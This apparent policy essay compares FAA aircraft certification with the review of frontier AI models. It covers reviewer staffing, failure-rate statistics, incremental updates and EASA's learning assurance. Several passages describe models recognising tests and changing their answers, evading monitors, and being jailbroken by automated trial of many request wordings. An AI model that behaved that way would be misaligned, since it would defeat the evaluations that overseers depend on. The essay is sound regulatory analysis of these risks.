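AI systems could take over part of this work. They can run benchmarks, read thousands of test transcripts, attack a model's safeguards, and look for gaps between a developer's evidence and the requirements. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cites a finding by the British institute that frontier models can complete cybersecurity tasks that would need a professional with more than ten years' experience.

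An AI reviewer would affect staffing much as a delegate does. If AI did half the work in the main case and checking it took a fifth of the time saved, the agency would need 96 people instead of 160. Checking might take longer, though, because an AI reviewer can make the same mistake in every file it reads, while a human team is more likely to include someone who notices the mistake.

Suppose an AI reviewer reads 100,000 transcripts and reports no serious misbehaviour. Staff then reread 300 at random and find nothing either. They can be about 95 per cent confident that it missed misbehaviour in fewer than 1 per cent of transcripts, because at a rate of 1 per cent they would probably have found at least one case:

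**0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05**

Checking one per cent of 100,000 transcripts still means reading 1,000. A random sample is a good way to discover that an AI reviewer often makes mistakes, but a poor way to find a rare and dangerous act. Staff should also plant transcripts with known faults and count how many the AI reviewer finds, though the reviewer may still miss real faults that are subtler than the planted ones.

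The most capable AI reviewer may come from the company under review, which would create a conflict of interest, and it might share the blind spots of the model it is examining. Adding a second reviewer from another developer would help, but the two may have been trained on much of the same data. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports that frontier models can detect tests with up to 80 per cent accuracy and change their answers. An AI reviewer might do the same when staff check it, so staff should mix these checks into its ordinary work.

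People would still have to decide which risks to test and whether the evidence is good enough. They would also need to keep doing some reviews without AI, or they could lose the skill to check its work, as FAA engineers became less familiar with systems whose review they had delegated. AI also speeds up developers. If it halved the hours in each review but developers released twice as many models, the agency would again need 160 reviewers.

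## Where the comparison with aircraft breaks down

Even with enough reviewers, an AI regulator assessing frontier models would lack four advantages that the FAA has. An engineer reviewing an aircraft can compare evidence with a written limit, and the aircraft resembles earlier ones, changes slowly and behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. Aviation relies on some of these advantages less than its critics think, but others are hard to replace.

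### Limits on failure

Aviation has numerical limits on how often a dangerous failure may occur. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guide to the rule on aircraft systems, sets stricter limits for failures with worse effects. The last two columns of the table below show how long a test would have to run without a failure to give 95 per cent confidence that a system meets its limit.

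| Effect of the failure | Limit | Failure-free flight hours needed | Time with 100 aircraft flying nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major, such as a significant rise in the crew's workload | About 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 4 months |
| Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 34 years |
| Catastrophic, with multiple deaths | About 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

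If a system fails on average once in a billion hours, the chance that it gets through 3 billion hours without failing is

**e<sup>−3</sup> ≈ 0.05**

A system that only just met the catastrophic limit would therefore pass such a test about one time in 20, and a worse system would pass less often.

AI has no agreed equivalent of these limits. Developers and governments have not settled what counts as a catastrophic failure of a model, or whether to measure failure rates per hour, per conversation or per task. Critics of the comparison can reasonably ask what standard an AI engineer would check a model against.

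But aviation cannot demonstrate its strictest limit by testing either. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, engineers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see the first failure. Finding and fixing faults during testing does not help enough. They took the error records of six real programs, assumed that each would keep improving at the same rate, and calculated how long it would take to find the last fault that mattered. Their estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

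#### What aviation relies on instead

Aircraft designers must assume that any single part may fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and make sure the failure would not be catastrophic. They then calculate the odds of several parts failing together. If each of two pumps fails on one flight in 10,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail on one flight in 100 million. Engineers can test the pumps enough to confirm the first figure, then multiply to get the second.

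This works much less well for software, because programmers tend to make the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which researchers had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. For complex systems, the FAA therefore also accepts *development assurance*, a disciplined process for finding errors in the requirements, the design and the finished product. In some cases, such as emergency lighting, the FAA doesn't use a probability at all and instead requires design features or specific reliability tests, because too many things affect an evacuation for anyone to calculate the odds of a failure that matters.

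Even the one-in-a-billion figure began as a rough allocation. In the 1960s British officials working on Concorde, the supersonic airliner, put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours. They guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, and later assumed that an airliner had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures:

**1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000**

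The FAA still uses the result, but only to support engineers' judgement. A design that meets the numerical target does not comply if experience shows that the failure can happen.

An AI regulator could therefore start without a precise limit. It could require, for example, that no single broken safeguard would let a model give a user instructions for a weapon. It would still lack the record of real accidents that the British officials could start from, because nobody has one for catastrophes caused by AI. It also could not count on parts to fail independently, as the officials could with many mechanical parts.

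Suppose a model attempts something harmful in one task in 10,000, and a second model that monitors it misses one harmful act in 100. If the two errors are independent, a harmful act gets through once in a million tasks. If the monitor misses exactly the acts the first model disguises well, the rate could be as high as one in 10,000. Ordinary tests may not show which rate applies. In a similar example from Butler and Finelli, engineers could run a pair of programs for 100 years without seeing them fail together and still overestimate their combined reliability a thousandfold.

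AI has one advantage in testing. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can establish very low failure rates if a system handles few inputs in normal use and engineers can test it much faster. A regulator can run many copies of a model at once, and 3 million test conversations without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. But someone, or some other model, must judge every answer correctly, and the test conversations must resemble real ones. A product that handled 100 million conversations a day could also meet that limit and still fail about 100 times a day, which might be tolerable if the failures were rude answers but not if they were working weapon designs.

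### Long service records

Airliners turn out to be very reliable, which is puzzling if tests cannot show that they are as reliable as the rules require. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues that even the most rigorous assessment may contain errors nobody can detect, because tests and models never reproduce the world exactly. This problem gets worse with each extra nine of reliability. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer explains that to go from 99.99 to 99.999 per cent, engineers must anticipate events that occur once in 100,000 hours instead of once in 10,000.

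In "The Aviation Paradox", Downer attributes the industry's success to three habits. Manufacturers change their designs very slowly. Airlines fly thousands of near-identical aircraft almost continuously, so rare faults show up. Investigators work out the cause of each failure, and engineers correct it in later designs. After two de Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, engineers learned that square window corners concentrated stress, which pressure tests had failed to reveal. According to Downer, the FAA mostly predicts a new airliner's reliability from its predecessors' record, whatever the official paperwork suggests.

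Manufacturers have given up a good deal to keep this advantage. Electronic flight controls and composite materials were both expected to save weight and fuel, but civil manufacturers did not adopt them until air forces had used them for decades.

Concorde is Downer's main example of what happens otherwise. Its wings, alloys, cruising height and speed were all new to civil aviation. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights before one crashed near Paris in 2000. Downer concludes that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. One crash is too little evidence for a precise figure, but it counts against the aircraft. If Concorde's true rate had been one crash in a million flights, the chance of any crash in 50,000 flights would have been only about 5 per cent.

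Frontier models resemble Concorde more than a new Boeing, because developers build each one to do things that earlier models could not. The record of earlier models is therefore least informative about the new abilities, which concern regulators most. Models do accumulate experience very quickly, and one with 100 million conversations a day would have 3 billion within a month. But its developer may replace it before anyone has learned much from those conversations, and some failures are harder to notice than a plane crash, since a person who gets useful help with a poison will not report it.

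Aviation also learned from accidents that each killed hundreds of people at most. If the worst AI failures could kill far more, society cannot wait for a few of them to happen before improving the next design. Regulators would have to learn from near misses, such as the attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, and hope that minor failures have the same causes as major ones.

Downer's argument is a strong reason not to promise that an approved model is as safe as an approved airliner, but a weaker reason not to review models at all. Downer thinks regulators cannot know how reliable nuclear reactors are, because there are too few of them and their designs vary too much, but governments still examine reactor designs before anyone builds them. A review can find serious faults without proving that none remain. A regulator could also copy the aviation industry's caution by keeping new models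 out of the most dangerous uses until they have a track record in safer ones.

### Years of review and weeks between models

Boeing waited almost five years for approval of the 737 MAX, whereas in early 2025 developers released a very large AI model about every ten days. If a regulator took four months to review a model and its developer had a successor ready after six, customers would have the approved model for only two months before it was out of date.

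The contrast is smaller than it looks. A manufacturer spends much of the certification period designing, building and flying the aircraft, while the agency works alongside. Training a large model also takes months, and *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator use that time to settle the requirements. A regulator can also run software tests in parallel. With 1,000 copies of a model, it could finish in a day tests that would take a single copy almost three years. It could not speed up trials with human volunteers or data centre inspections this way.

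A regulator could save more time by reviewing only what has changed, as the FAA does for modified airliners. This would work well for changes outside the model, such as to a filter that blocks certain requests or a list of websites the model may visit, because engineers can say fairly precisely what those changes affect.

Retraining an AI model can change any of the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, whereas lengthening an airliner's cabin leaves its windshield unchanged. A developer trying only to make a model better at writing code may also make it better at breaking into computers. The regulator could not assume that earlier test results still held, so it would have to repeat its tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards. It could automate many of these tests and reuse its earlier findings about the company's security and management.

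An AI regulator would also need a rule for deciding which changes are small. Downer doubts that even aviation regulators could define a "light modification" perfectly, and the MAX showed what can go wrong when a company treats a powerful new function as a minor addition. The regulator could base the rule on measured behaviour instead of the developer's description, and compare each version with the last one it fully reviewed. If it compared each version only with the one before, a developer could make ten updates that each raised novices' success at laboratory tasks by one percentage point. None would look important, but together they would use up the ten-point allowance in the earlier biology test example.

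### People who look for the weak point

The FAA's failure rates cover birds, lightning and worn parts, but not deliberate attempts to crash the aircraft. The FAA's guide excludes "sabotage or other similar intentional acts" from the external events that designers must consider. Engineers can estimate how often a bird will hit the windshield because birds do not aim for its weakest part.

People who misuse an AI model do look for weaknesses. Suppose its safeguards fail against one in 10,000 differently worded requests for dangerous help. An ordinary user would probably never find a request that works. Someone who used a program to try 50,000 of them would almost certainly succeed:

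**1 − 0.9999<sup>50,000</sup> ≈ 0.993**

That person could then publish the wording, and anyone could use it. The average failure rate would say very little about the danger.

Aviation deals with deliberate attacks too, but mostly through separate standards and methods. The FAA's guide lists industry documents on aircraft security alongside those on safety. An AI regulator would need to combine the two kinds of work, because the same model can do harm by mistake or at a user's request. For misuse, it could measure how much time, skill and money its own experts need to break the safeguards. This measure is less precise than a failure rate and becomes outdated when someone invents a better attack, so the regulator would have to repeat the measurement after release.

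### Models that recognise a test

Unlike aircraft windshields, frontier models can often recognise when they are being tested and change their answers, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reported in 2026.

Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of a regulator's tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does. If it passes 3,000 tests, the regulator may conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it misbehaves in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks. But only 600 of those tests show how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. They support an upper limit of about one in 200 on its rate of misbehaviour in that situation, and the regulator doesn't know which 600 they are. The true position may be worse, because a test in which a model could steal its own files or disable its monitor is more likely to look staged than a request to fix a spreadsheet.

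The nearest precedent for an AI model that behaves better when it recognises a test is Volkswagen's device for cheating in emissions tests. Regulators can catch such a device by measuring a car's emissions on an ordinary road. An AI regulator could similarly build its tests from records of real use, and compare a model's behaviour after release with its behaviour in the tests. The regulator could also look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test, or suppress those signs and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Each method needs more access than developers usually give outsiders, and researchers do not yet know how reliable the methods that look inside the model are.

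Volkswagen's engineers had also installed the device on purpose, so someone at the company knew about it. A model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone at the developer intending it. The developer could then sign a false statement that its model complies while honestly believing it.

### Whether approval suits frontier AI at all

A comparison with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American agency that approves medicines, raises these problems too. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine *approval regulation*, under which a company must carry out a required minimum of experiments and the government bases its licence at least partly on the results. The FAA's type certificate fits this description. Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval regulation would suit frontier AI badly if governments applied it simplistically, and they name four areas where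 it fits poorly.

An AI product is harder to define than an aircraft, which has drawings and specifications that define it. A regulator could identify a model by the numbers that training produced, but the model's abilities also depend on the tools, instructions and safeguards around it. A bank and a school could use the same model in products with very different risks.

The comparison also breaks down under *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which people cannot put odds on the possible outcomes or may not even know what they are. Engineers can estimate how often birds hit windshields, but nobody can estimate how often AI models will cause a kind of harm that none has yet caused. The FAA can use special conditions to write rules for a new danger, but only after somebody has thought of that danger.

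Some harms from AI may also spread beyond where they began. The FAA can ground every aircraft of a dangerous design, but no regulator can recall every copy of a model once its developer has published the weights or a thief has copied them. A mistaken approval is therefore harder to correct for AI than for aircraft, so approval before release matters more.

Finally, one company may train an AI model, another adapt it and a third sell the product that people use. Aviation handles long supply chains by making one applicant answer for the whole aircraft. This does not always work even when the companies have contracts with each other, as problems with the Boeing 787's batteries showed. The developer of a freely downloadable model may have no contract with the people who change it, and may never learn who they are.

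Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of requiring approval. They think governments could overcome some of these difficulties by experimenting with policy, learning from other kinds of AI regulation, and improving how they evaluate and test models. On this view, a government should gain experience with lighter rules before it decides whether to require approval. Better tests would help most with uncertainty about harm. They would help less with the division of work among companies, which requires clear legal duties, or with model theft, which requires good security before release.

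*Certified Safe*, which cites Carpenter and Ezell, also recommends that governments prepare before applying approval regulation to frontier models. It notes that by May 2024 the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. The FDA could judge each device against a stated medical purpose, which a general-purpose model does not have.

Starting with lighter rules is risky because a model could cause a disaster before governments have learned enough to prevent it. But if governments require approval before they can tell a safe model from a dangerous one, they may delay useful products and give the public false confidence in the ones that pass. Which mistake is worse depends mainly on how soon models could cause a disaster and how quickly safety tests improve.

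### Machine learning inside aircraft

Aviation agencies face a small version of the same problem, because manufacturers want to use machine learning in aircraft. These agencies have certified software for decades, and an AI regulator could borrow their methods if those methods worked for neural networks.

The usual method depends on tracing requirements to code and tests. If an airliner's software must warn the pilots when two altitude readings differ by more than 200 feet, an engineer can point to that requirement, the lines of code that implement it, and the tests that check those lines. Engineers can also trace code back to requirements and question any code that serves none.

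Now suppose a neural network must find the runway in camera images. Its designers train it on many thousands of images, which produces a large set of numbers. No particular group of those numbers carries out the requirement to recognise a runway in rain. The engineer can trace the program that runs the network, but the decisions come from what the network learned. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, says that regulators must therefore also assess the training data and how the model was validated. An accurate network may still fail in rare weather or when a sensor gives incomplete data.

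The European agency, EASA, accepts that its old approach is not enough. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September that it may be difficult to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones. It has developed a method called *learning assurance*, which adds a second sequence of checks, on data preparation, training and validation, to the usual one that runs from requirements to tests (*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems*, 2026). The applicant must show, for example, that the training pictures represent the conditions in which the aircraft will fly.

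#### What the agencies allow

EASA sorts aviation AI into levels by how much people rely on it.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions | Sorts old maintenance records |
| 1 | Helps a person understand or decide | Points out the runway to the pilots |
| 2 | Makes some decisions or acts under human oversight | Adjusts the approach while the pilots supervise |
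| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Lands the aircraft by itself |

On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI. They are meant to prepare the industry for requirements at levels 1 and 2, and cover systems trained on labelled or unlabelled data, according to *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025). *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that the proposal leaves room for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to each part of aviation. In June 2026 it published a draft of its third set of technical guidance on AI.

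*Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the FAA can already regulate AI in aircraft under its existing powers. But it finds gaps in how the agency assures software and tests systems, and warns that a lack of in-house expertise could hold regulators back. The FAA's plan for AI safety separates *learned* systems, whose training ends before they enter service, from *learning* systems, which continue to change in use and would need extra monitoring in flight. The distinction is useful because a learned system at least stays the same after engineers have tested it.

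Both agencies are still some way from a settled method. In May 2026, *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* described the regulators' efforts as fragmented, exploratory and often limited to uses with little autonomy. If experienced agencies are moving this carefully with networks that do one job, a new regulator should not expect to write a complete standard for frontier models in a year or two.

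Their work does suggest that regulators could limit how much depends on a network instead of trying to understand every part of it. Under EASA's approach, a company may not have to qualify an AI tool if something else fully and independently verifies its output. If a conventional system checks the runway's position by satellite and rejects any answer from the network that is too far off, the network can make mistakes without endangering the aircraft. The regulator can then concentrate on the checking system, which engineers can trace in the ordinary way.

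It is much easier to define a system's uses and check its outputs when the system has one job. EASA suggests that authorities ask what a system is for, where its limits lie and what people should not use it for. The maker of a runway detector can answer in a page. These questions are harder for the developer of a frontier model, because part of the model's selling point is that customers will find uses the developer did not think of. The outputs are also harder to check, since no simple program can tell whether an essay, a business plan and computer code are all safe.

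An aviation agency could still approve a frontier model for one task, such as helping pilots find the right page of a manual. It would examine that task and the safeguards around it, but would not need to find out whether the same model could help someone make a weapon when used elsewhere.
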